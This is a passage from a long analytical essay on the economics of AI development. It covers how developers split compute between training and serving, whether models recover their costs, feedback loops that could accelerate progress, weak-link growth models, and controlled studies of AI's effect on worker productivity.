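where E is the amount of computation a dollar buys. A larger model costs more to train and also more to run on every token. Hao and Merrill treat data as free.

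The developer can then solve its problem in stages. For any given model, it lowers the price to sell more tokens until a further cut would reduce its profit. If the demand curve is a straight line, it sells half as many tokens as it would if it charged only what serving costs. It also matches the amount of training data to the number of parameters, so that it doesn't pay for an excess of either. The only remaining choice is how large to make the model.

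When money is the limit, cheaper computation leads a developer to train larger models and generally to spend more on them. When data is the limit, cheaper computation leads it to spend less, because a developer that has already used all its data gains nothing from more parameters, and better chips just make the same training run cheaper. If hardware improves by 37% a year and nothing else changes, the data-limited developer's best training budget falls by 27% a year. Doubling the data would justify four times the spending. An outsider who saw training budgets fall might therefore blame weak customer demand when the cause was a shortage of data.

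### Is training spend growing too fast?

Hao and Merrill compared their model with three trends reported by Epoch AI. Computation per dollar was growing 1.37x a year, algorithmic efficiency 3x, and the computation used to train leading models 5x. They calculated that at γ = 0, profitable training spending could grow by at most 4.1x a year, so the actual 5x looked too fast. At γ = −1 the limit was 7.6x, though their formula and inputs give about 8.6x, which doesn't affect their argument. The 5x trend would be only just profitable at γ = −0.77, where each improvement in quality wins almost as many customers as the one before. They concluded that current spending is consistent with some version of their model, but not the default one.

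Hao and Merrill's comparison appears to mix units. Their ceilings are for growth in spending, while the 5x figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* is for growth in computation. Dividing 5x by hardware gains of 1.37x gives spending growth of about 3.6x a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5x for training costs. Both are below the 4.1x ceiling, which reverses Hao and Merrill's conclusion at γ = 0. However, Epoch AI's range for growth in computation is 4x to 6x, and 6x would mean spending growth of 4.4x, which is above the ceiling.

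Another problem has the opposite effect. A 3x annual gain in algorithmic efficiency normally means that each year the same capability takes a third as much computation as the year before. Hao and Merrill instead treat it as a threefold gain in two terms that multiply quality directly. Because quality rises slowly with computation in their model, this is equivalent to cutting the computation needed by a factor of about 39 every year, far more than anyone has measured.

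Hao and Merrill's ceilings are also loose, and they suggest that future work could tighten them. Leaving out serving costs, which become small relative to the price as chips improve, lets us solve for the best budget directly. At γ = −1, revenue then rises with the 0.3 power of effective computation (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and the developer should spend 30% of revenue on training. Each year a dollar buys about 4.1 times as much effective computation, so the best budget grows by a factor of 4.1 to the power 0.3/0.7, or about 1.8. Higher values of γ give slower growth. With this correction, the model implies that spending is growing too fast throughout the range Hao and Merrill consider.

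But it also assumes that demand for a given quality never changes, so it leaves out adoption. If more firms learned to use models of the same quality, the developer would have more revenue to cover its training costs. At γ = −1, a market that grew by just under 60% a year at fixed quality would be enough to justify spending growth of 3.5x. Hao and Merrill's comparison is therefore a weak basis for calling training excessive unless we know how fast adoption would grow if models stayed the same. Amodei and Patel disagreed about this.

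The model is more informative about elasticity. At γ = −1 it implies an e of about 0.3, so doubling training spend raises revenue by 23%. At γ = 0 the elasticity keeps falling as quality rises, and is lower still for an established product. Even at an e of 0.3, another dollar of training would earn Amodei's firm only 90 cents. Anyone who defends an even split needs a reason to think revenue responds more strongly to training spend than this.

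One possible reason is that customers' needs don't follow Hao and Merrill's pattern. They acknowledge that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might set γ below −1, so that each improvement wins more customers than the last. They suggest that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have meant something like this when he wrote that the value of increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Another possible reason is competition.

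### What rivals add to the return

A monopolist can gain customers only from people who aren't yet buying, while a developer with rivals can also take customers from them and risks losing its own. Hao and Merrill say that competition could change the best level of training spending, but they don't estimate by how much.

Zhang and colleagues use OpenRouter data to estimate some of the missing numbers. They measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale, and estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share of use by about fifteen. Leading models improve by roughly one standard deviation each year. If a developer with 27% of the market stopped releasing models while its rivals carried on, it would lose 87% of its share in a year. If all the developers of closed models stopped together, each would lose only about 41% of its share, to models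 whose weights anyone can download.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. A leading developer's computation grows 5x a year and its algorithmic efficiency 3x, which together give the roughly 15x annual growth in effective computation needed to keep pace. If computation and efficiency are interchangeable, a developer that alone spends 1% more on training raises its revenue by about 0.8%. When every developer spends 1% more, each one's revenue rises by about 0.2%.

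The first number is probably too high for a developer's whole business, because OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most. The second is probably too low, because it leaves out any growth in the total market that better models bring. The gap between them is still large enough to explain why a developer might train heavily even if the industry as a whole earned little from it. Hao and Merrill's 0.3 is closer to the figure for the whole industry, as one would expect for a monopolist.

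Competition can also squeeze margins. Amodei expects three or four developers to survive, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive. He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce while taking the others' output as given, and prices stay above cost. In the textbook version with identical products, the gross margin is

margin = 1 / (number of firms × price elasticity of demand)

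With three firms, and customers who buy 1% less when the price rises by 1%, the margin is 33%. Amodei's hypothetical firm has a 67% margin, which would require customers to be half as sensitive to price. He answered that models differ in style and in the kinds of coding they are good at, so he expects developers to differ from one another more than cloud companies do.

Patel thought a developer's profit margin depends on how good the customer's alternatives are, so developers can make money only while they keep improving their models. Amodei disagreed, but Zhang and colleagues' estimates mostly support Patel, at least for customers who can switch easily.

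Zhang and colleagues tested whether a race of this kind wastes money by comparing the profit that a better model takes from rivals with the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. The profit is about three quarters of the benefit, so they conclude that developers improve their models too little from society's point of view. That result assumes that rivals don't respond, but a simulated race between two developers gives a similar result. In the simulation, a planner who counted customers' benefits would release models more often than the competitors do, and a cartel would release them less often. These results don't give investors a reason to spend more, because investors can't collect the benefits that customers keep.

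### Whether one model pays for itself

Amodei argues that developers are financially stronger than their losses make them look, because each model is profitable. In the example he gave Patel, a developer spends $1 billion on training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it earns $2 billion over its life. The developer also spends $10 billion that year on training the model's successor, so it loses $7 billion for the year. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an earlier example that Amodei gave to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In that example, a model that cost $100 million to train brought in $200 million of revenue, which at a gross margin of 50% would only just cover the training cost.

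The $4 billion model earns $3 of gross profit for each dollar spent on training it. A developer of such models makes an annual profit only if each one costs less than three times as much to train as the one before. If training costs kept rising by 3.5x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the developer would lose money every year, even though each model earned more than it cost to train. Amodei expects the increases to level off, because computing power can't triple every year in an economy that he thinks might grow by 10–20%.

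Patel objected that the successor isn't really a separate business. He said that without it, the developer would profit for two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model. If so, part of the $10 billion goes toward keeping the developer's existing revenue.

Two months is only slightly pessimistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and about 96% in a year. Price cuts account for almost none of this decline. Developers usually keep a version on sale for about sixteen months but announce its retirement after eleven, when it has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

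Market growth offsets some of this. On OpenRouter, it offset nearly all of the loss for versions still on sale after a year. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, those versions' sales would have fallen by 67–78%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in a market that isn't growing, a version earns about as much over its whole life as it would in five months at its early run rate. In a market growing roughly as fast as those two developers' revenue, it earns the equivalent of six to eight months.

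At a gross margin of 60%, a version needs early annualized sales of around three times its training cost. A $500 million final training run would require sales of about $1.3–1.6 billion a year within a month of launch. Zhang and colleagues could estimate actual gross profit for ten closed models, most with low confidence. It ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the final run, with a median of 2.6.

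That median is close to the threefold return in Amodei's example. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the model versions they released that year. A version that earned 2.6 times the cost of its final run would cover about a quarter of its share of research computing costs, not counting salaries. Outcomes vary widely, so a few very successful versions could make up the difference. Amodei's claim is plausible for the typical model if it counts only the cost of the final run, but looks wrong if it also counts the cost of experiments.

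Sevilla and colleagues reached a similar result for GPT-5 with a different method. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue in the four months from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it in December. Revenue was about $6 billion and serving the models cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. At the same monthly profit, it would have needed ten months, rather than four, to recover that spending.

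Their choice of four months of research is arbitrary, as they acknowledge. Including earlier work on reasoning models would raise the research cost, and excluding research that will mainly help GPT-5's successors would lower it. They also deduct the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which was 40–50% of serving spend, from GPT-5's gross profit. Treating that cost as advertising would raise the gross profit to as much as $4 billion, still short of the $5 billion.

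Training could still be a good investment under either estimate, because when a version becomes obsolete, the developer keeps much of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues treat the developer's data, methods and partly trained models as a second asset, and find that it lasts much longer than a single version. After a release puts a developer ahead, its lead over other top developers shrinks by about 40–50% a year. The extra revenue does not measurably decline within the first year, although the estimate is imprecise.

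The best split between training and serving depends on how long the gains from training last. The rule T/S = e assumes that extra training raises revenue for one year. If the gain is worth L years of its initial value, the rule becomes T/S = e × L. A gain that disappears when the model version is replaced is worth about 0.4 years in a market that isn't growing, while one that fades as slowly as a developer's lead is worth between 1.4 and 2 years. With an elasticity of 0.6, Amodei's firm should spend $19 billion of its $100 billion on training in the first case, and as much as $55 billion in the second. Research produces both kinds of gain, and no developer publishes how its spending divides between them.

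## Models of the loop between research, revenue and computing power

A developer planning next year's training budget can take its researchers' productivity and the size of its market as given, but over several years both will change. Better models help with the research that produces their successors, and the revenue they earn pays for more chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, economists whose lead author works at the AI testing organisation METR, asked when these effects would be strong enough to cause what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In this scenario, the growth rate of capability keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay the same.

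### The research loop

The simplest model contains only researchers and algorithms. Researchers find improvements that add to algorithmic efficiency, and the efficiency already reached makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. Let p be the elasticity of the absolute rate of improvement with respect to existing efficiency. Percentage growth accelerates only if p is above 1. If p is 1, doubling efficiency doubles the absolute rate of improvement, so percentage growth stays the same. If p is 0, the absolute rate doesn't change when efficiency doubles, so percentage growth halves.

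Cunningham and colleagues report that p is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady growth has needed more and more research. Economists dispute this evidence. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites one team's estimate that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. It also cites newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found in more than four decades of company data that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar. If Fort's group is right, p may be higher than most growth models assume.

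The next model lets AI help with research. Let a be the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and r the elasticity of algorithmic improvement to capability. Better algorithms raise capability, which speeds up the search for better algorithms, and progress accelerates if

p + r × a > 1

Even if a laboratory handed all its research to AI, its progress could still slow down because good ideas were running out. If p is −1, for example, the condition is met only when r × a exceeds 2. The mathematician I. J. Good did not account for this when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

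A shortage of people, data or chips for experiments can also weaken r. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) derived that if a laboratory allocates a fixed budget optimally, making its machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending, so a 20% share gives a 0.2% gain. That share shrinks as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, so r falls unless machines also take on new tasks.

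### Where demand enters

So far the laboratory has had a fixed amount of computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues then let the laboratory buy more of both as output grows, which requires several more elasticities.

| Symbol | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| p | Of algorithmic improvement to existing algorithmic efficiency |
| r | Of algorithmic improvement to capability |
| a | Of capability to algorithmic efficiency |
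| t | Of capability to computing power for training |
| q | Of capability to data |
| x | Of algorithmic improvement to computing power for experiments |
| i | Of algorithmic improvement to computing power for running AI researchers |
| d | Of output to capability |

Progress now accelerates if

(r × a) / (1 − p) + d × (t + q) + d × a × (x + i) / (1 − p) > 1

The first term is the research loop, rearranged. The second is what they call the indirect economic loop, in which better models raise output, and the extra money buys training runs and data that improve the models further. This loop works even if nobody discovers a new algorithm. The third term is the direct economic loop, in which the money pays for experiments and AI researchers to improve the algorithms.

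Demand enters only through d. Output can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one company, and for a company d measures how much more customers pay when its models improve. Setting d to zero removes both economic loops and leaves

(r × a) / (1 − p) > 1

which is the same as p + r × a > 1, as long as p is below 1. A laboratory whose customers paid nothing extra for better models could therefore still accelerate, but only through research on the chips it already had.

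The formula also assumes that purchases of chips and data rise in proportion to output. Because investor funding can temporarily change that proportion, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that d could instead measure how much extra budget a better model brings in from any source. Under this definition, money from optimistic investors has the same effect as money from customers until the investors want it back.

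In a hypothetical example, p is −1, a and t are both 0.5, q is 0.1, and x and i add up to 0.8. One laboratory has an r of 1.2 and the other has an r of 4.4. The table shows the left side of the condition for each laboratory.

| Elasticity of output to capability (d) | Laboratory with weak research loop (r = 1.2) | Laboratory with strong research loop (r = 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
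| 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Demand decides whether the first laboratory accelerates. Its research loop contributes only 0.3, so d must be about 0.9 for the total to exceed 1. The second laboratory accelerates even if nobody pays more for its models, though good sales would strengthen the effect. Demand would also matter little if capability hardly responded to chips and data. If each unit of d added only 0.1 to the first laboratory's total, rather than 0.8, d would have to be 7.

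With a total below 1, progress would continue, but growth would gradually slow unless people kept adding researchers and money from outside the loop, as they have throughout the history of AI.

### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the research loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They split it into three factors:

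return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this kind of inference from historical growth rates the conventional approach. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale across many benchmarks, and get about 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to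 Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold improvement.

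The fourfold figure comes from engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research, quadrupling it multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

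The threshold is uncertain as well. The figure of 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 10x a year for all stages. If that is right and research inputs are still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

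Another way to check the middle factor is to assume that a laboratory spends its money efficiently. The factor then equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. This number compares the value of making AI researchers more capable with the value of running more of them. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers for the factor to reach 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. The range also comes partly from a 2023 study of much older models, so this check might be badly out of date.

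Leaving out the economic loops probably matters too. The product d × t is the elasticity of revenue with respect to training computation, which is close to the e that determines how a single developer should split its chips. For the industry as a whole, OpenRouter data gave an e of about 0.2, and Hao and Merrill's model gave about 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If effective computation grew 15-fold a year and caused all of the revenue growth, e would be about 0.4.

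These figures allow a rough estimate of the full condition, assuming that computing power has a two-thirds weight in research and leaving out data. The economic loops then add between 0.3 and 0.7. If a point of capability is worth 9%, the research loop adds about 0.6, so the total is between 0.9 and 1.2. If a point is worth only 3%, the total is between 0.5 and 0.9. So if the engineers are right about their own productivity, demand could decide whether progress accelerates, though its effect would be slow because of the wait for new data centres.

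Computing power may matter even more than this suggests. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, so some new methods may only work at large scale. In the extreme case, a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would reach a limit that it could pass only with more money. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because they had large budgets. If chips were scarce, they might look harder for methods that suit small runs.

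### When only research speeds up

The single number for capability hides the difference between narrow and broad capability. Only the narrow kind, which helps to improve AI algorithms, enters the research loop. Broad capability accelerates if

p + r × a + change in pass-through > 1

where r and a now refer to narrow capability. Pass-through is the elasticity of broad capability to algorithmic efficiency, and the last term is the percentage by which pass-through changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so research is accelerating. If pass-through falls by 0.3% for each 1% gain in efficiency, the total for broad capability is 0.9, and its growth slows down.

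In that case, a laboratory would train models more cheaply every month while its customers noticed less and less improvement, so sales would do little to pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow capability is likely to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, but not whether a business plan is good. They also think narrow progress could lead to broader progress. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very little experience.

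An acceleration in research can also be short-lived if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each costing $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making the same step another ten times cheaper saves only $4.5 million more. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress slows once the part AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost.

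### Weak links in the wider economy

Much the same arithmetic applies to GDP. In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied the idea behind Cowen's O-ring argument to a whole economy, where any scarce task, or weak link, holds down output. The Jones here is Charles Jones of Stanford, whose 1995 growth model is the one that Cunningham and colleagues start from. He and Christopher Tonetti asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. They found that output would be multiplied by

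(1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. The table applies their formula to three values of σ.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
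| Half of all paid work, one third of GDP | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times as large | 20 times as large | 8,000 times as large |

Even replacing everyone who works at a computer (the second row) adds only 19% at a σ of 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). Past growth in computing power is a precedent for such a small effect. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth per person has stayed close to its long-run average of 2% a year. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

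If he is right, the elasticity of GDP to capability is low and will stay low for a long time. A developer's revenue could still respond strongly, because 19% of an economy the size of America's is almost $6 trillion a year, more than fifty times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026. Developers' share of that would depend on competition. In Jones and Tonetti's model, competition pushes prices down to cost, so buyers spend nothing on the tasks that machines do infinitely well, and the gain goes to whoever supplies the tasks that are still scarce. Weak links may therefore reduce a developer's revenue more through falling prices than through slow GDP growth.

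In a second exercise, Jones and Tonetti let automation spread over time and speed up research. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Growth can explode without population growth only if their measure of total feedback exceeds 1, and it is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second. Weak links slow the explosion in the second case but don't prevent it.

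Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is a weak point. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. Their main estimate is that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the tool overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two.

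Similar models can also give far more dramatic results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) supplied the general theory behind the condition with economic loops. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other research sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper found that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough. The two groups disagree more about how quickly machines will automate the weak links than about whether weak links exist, and neither can settle that from past data.

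### What GATE implies about investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole loop for the world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner uses some computing power to train models, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and the rest to run "digital workers" that do those tasks. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective computation automates an equal share of tasks. For example, if full automation takes 10,000 times as much computation as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that were left at the threshold. The extra output then pays for more chips, though buying them quickly costs disproportionately more, and wear and obsolescence remove about 30% of the stock each year.

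Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, which was exceptionally large for its time, involved a commitment of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain the result by the value of automating work sooner. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so if full automation produced that much extra value, having it six months earlier would be worth about $25 trillion. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) adds that most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value, because the planner can foresee the returns.

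Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the figure. Allowing for benefits that investors can't collect barely changed it. When they also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. They aren't sure why the gap between the model and actual investment is so large, and they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

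GATE's $25 trillion figure is weak evidence about whether demand limits AI progress, because the model leaves out most of what might limit demand. In GATE, enough computing power eventually automates any task, even physical ones, without extra equipment such as robots, and firms adopt new AI capabilities immediately. The model's planner also counts every benefit to consumers, whereas a developer earns only what it can charge. The $25 trillion is roughly what would be worth spending if deployment were instant and every useful model found buyers, so it can't show that a developer would get its money back.

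GATE also has milder weak links. It sets how well tasks substitute for one another at the equivalent of a σ of about 0.6. With that value in Jones and Tonetti's formula, making a third of the economy free would raise output by 87% instead of 19%. The comparison is loose, since GATE applies the setting only to labour tasks, but it helps to explain why Potlogea and Ho find that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. They consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI calls some of the predictions unrealistic and advises readers to treat them as qualitative. Its *Impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as unfinished work.

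### Using the models before anyone has measured the elasticities

The accuracy of these models' forecasts depends on the elasticities used, but some conclusions hold for any values. Slow GDP growth can't show that the research loop is weak, because d doesn't appear in the term for that loop. A forecast of explosive or modest growth should include a value for σ, because raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from 19% to 238%.

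The models also show which measurements would be most useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI systems that do research. They would also like laboratories to give randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra computing power and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, each limits the benefit of adding more of the other.

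The demand elasticity is harder to estimate from company records, because they also reflect the spread of adoption. A developer could separate the two effects by giving a random sample of customers a better model at the old price and measuring how much more they use it than other customers use the old one. This experiment would miss people who sign up because of the better model, but it would show how much existing customers want the extra capability.

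## Controlled tests: do better models do more valuable work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali ran an experiment similar to randomly giving some customers better models, but measured how much work people got done instead of what they would pay.

### Giving people different models

Merali hired 300 professional translators through freelance websites and randomly assigned each to use one of thirteen language models or none. They translated short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Everyone earned $10 for the full set, plus $2 for each text that experienced translators graded at least six out of seven, which rewarded both speed and quality.

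Translators took ten minutes per text on their own and just under seven with a model. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model cut the time by another 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. These returns are log-linear, like the ones Amodei described, but they appear in finished work. Translators who had been slow on a trial text without AI gained the most. A tenfold increase saved them 21% of their time, compared with 5% for the fast ones.

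The models saved an average of 187 seconds per text, and ten times as much training computation would save about 51 seconds more, a 27% increase. If customers paid in proportion to the time they saved, 1% more training computation would raise what they paid by roughly 0.1%, an elasticity of about 0.1. Market data and economic models suggest a higher elasticity for the whole industry, between 0.2 and 0.4. The 0.1 estimate leaves out the value of better grades and of new customers who had no use for the weaker model, both of which would raise it.

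A second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. One was to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. A grade of five or more out of seven doubled the $15 fee.

Merali found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, and attributed 56% of the gain to more training computation and 44% to better algorithms. Part of the 8% reflects the difference between having a model and having none, because the calculation treats people without AI as though they had a model from November 2022. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in training computation cut the time by about 6%, with an uncertainty range from 16% faster to 6% slower.

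Both problems also affect the split between computation and algorithms. Merali calculates the yearly gain from computation using data from the AI users, subtracts it from the 8%, and counts the rest as algorithmic progress. Any part of the 8% that comes from merely having a model is therefore counted as algorithmic progress too.

The paper's figure for the benefit of using any model is also too high. Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, but that figure relies on the baseline for a single profession and task. Compared with the control group's average of $0.98 a minute, the gain is 50–57%. Average time per task fell by only about 100 seconds out of 1,600, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A minority of very fast finishers probably accounts for most of the rise in earnings.

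The quality results are more informative about what limits the value of better models. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. When Merali had models do the same tasks alone, the models' grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who used a model averaged about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

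Merali suggests that people work up to a fixed standard and then stop. That doesn't fit well with the bonus, which required a score of five. The strongest models' answers would usually have earned it if people had left them unedited. Perhaps the participants couldn't tell which drafts were already better than anything they could write. The estimates are imprecise enough that assisted quality could have risen by about a quarter of a point per tenfold increase, which is still only half the improvement in the models themselves.

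In this experiment, researchers had produced a better model, but the buyer's output hardly improved. This is a deployment limit, because an employer could get better reports by changing who edits them. The result may not extend to the products that developers sell now, because participants had only a plain chat window. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a Gantt chart and emailing it, Merali couldn't detect a reliable gain from AI.

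### Programmers on their own projects

Unlike Merali's participants, who were new to their tasks, the programmers in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) knew their work very well. They listed tasks they wanted to do on their own software projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

*IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, summarises the results. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, completed 246 tasks, mainly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), METR attributed the slowdown partly to the effort of reviewing and correcting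 the model's suggestions.

The gap between what users believed and what was measured is a reason to distrust users' impressions in general, including those of the Anthropic engineers who think Claude has made them four times as productive.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | AI tools | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
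|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the original trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the later trial | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have improved by far more than 8% in a year. However, the interval for their later result includes zero effect, and they may have become better at using AI as well as having better models.

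METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

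A participant described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A hypothetical developer has two such jobs and eight ordinary ones. Each ordinary job takes 5 hours without AI and 4.75 with it. If the developer submits only the ordinary jobs, METR measures a time saving of 5%. All ten jobs together would take 80 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of nearly half.

The larger number could easily overstate the AI's value, because the developer might never have done the job if it took twenty hours. Participants told METR that they had changed which tasks they attempted because of agents (models set up to use software and carry out many steps by themselves). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and got a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall, but only by choosing assumptions that favour high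 speedups.

The refusals are some evidence of demand. Someone who turns down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI presumably values it, even if it saves less time than they think. But METR paid $150 an hour in the original trial and believes the lower rate also discouraged people from taking part.

Timing individual tasks is becoming less useful because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR is considering experiments that assign whole developers to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but might discourage even more of them from joining. A METR survey from May 2026 has separate questions about speed and about the value of what people produce, though METR warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

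### From faster workers to a more productive firm

An employer benefits from a faster programmer only if the rest of the firm can use the extra code. Field experiments can come closer to measuring this benefit because they take place during normal work. Cui and colleagues ran three with software developers, in a paper revised in 2025, and *AI-driven Software Development* reports that the productivity gains depended strongly on the setting. An older study of call-centre workers by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a 14% gain, which Merali attributes to a model from 2020–21. These results make it hard to dismiss workplace gains as an artefact of online experiments, but they compare AI with no AI, so they provide little evidence about the return on improving the models.

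*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes automatically recorded data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Faros didn't assign AI at random, so the teams that used it most may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits Cowen's argument about weak links. Writing code came to take little effort, and checking it became the bottleneck. Such a firm could gain a great deal from a model that made fewer mistakes, but would gain little from one that only wrote code faster.

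### Models working alone on paid projects

Some tests have AI agents do the work alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the index contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

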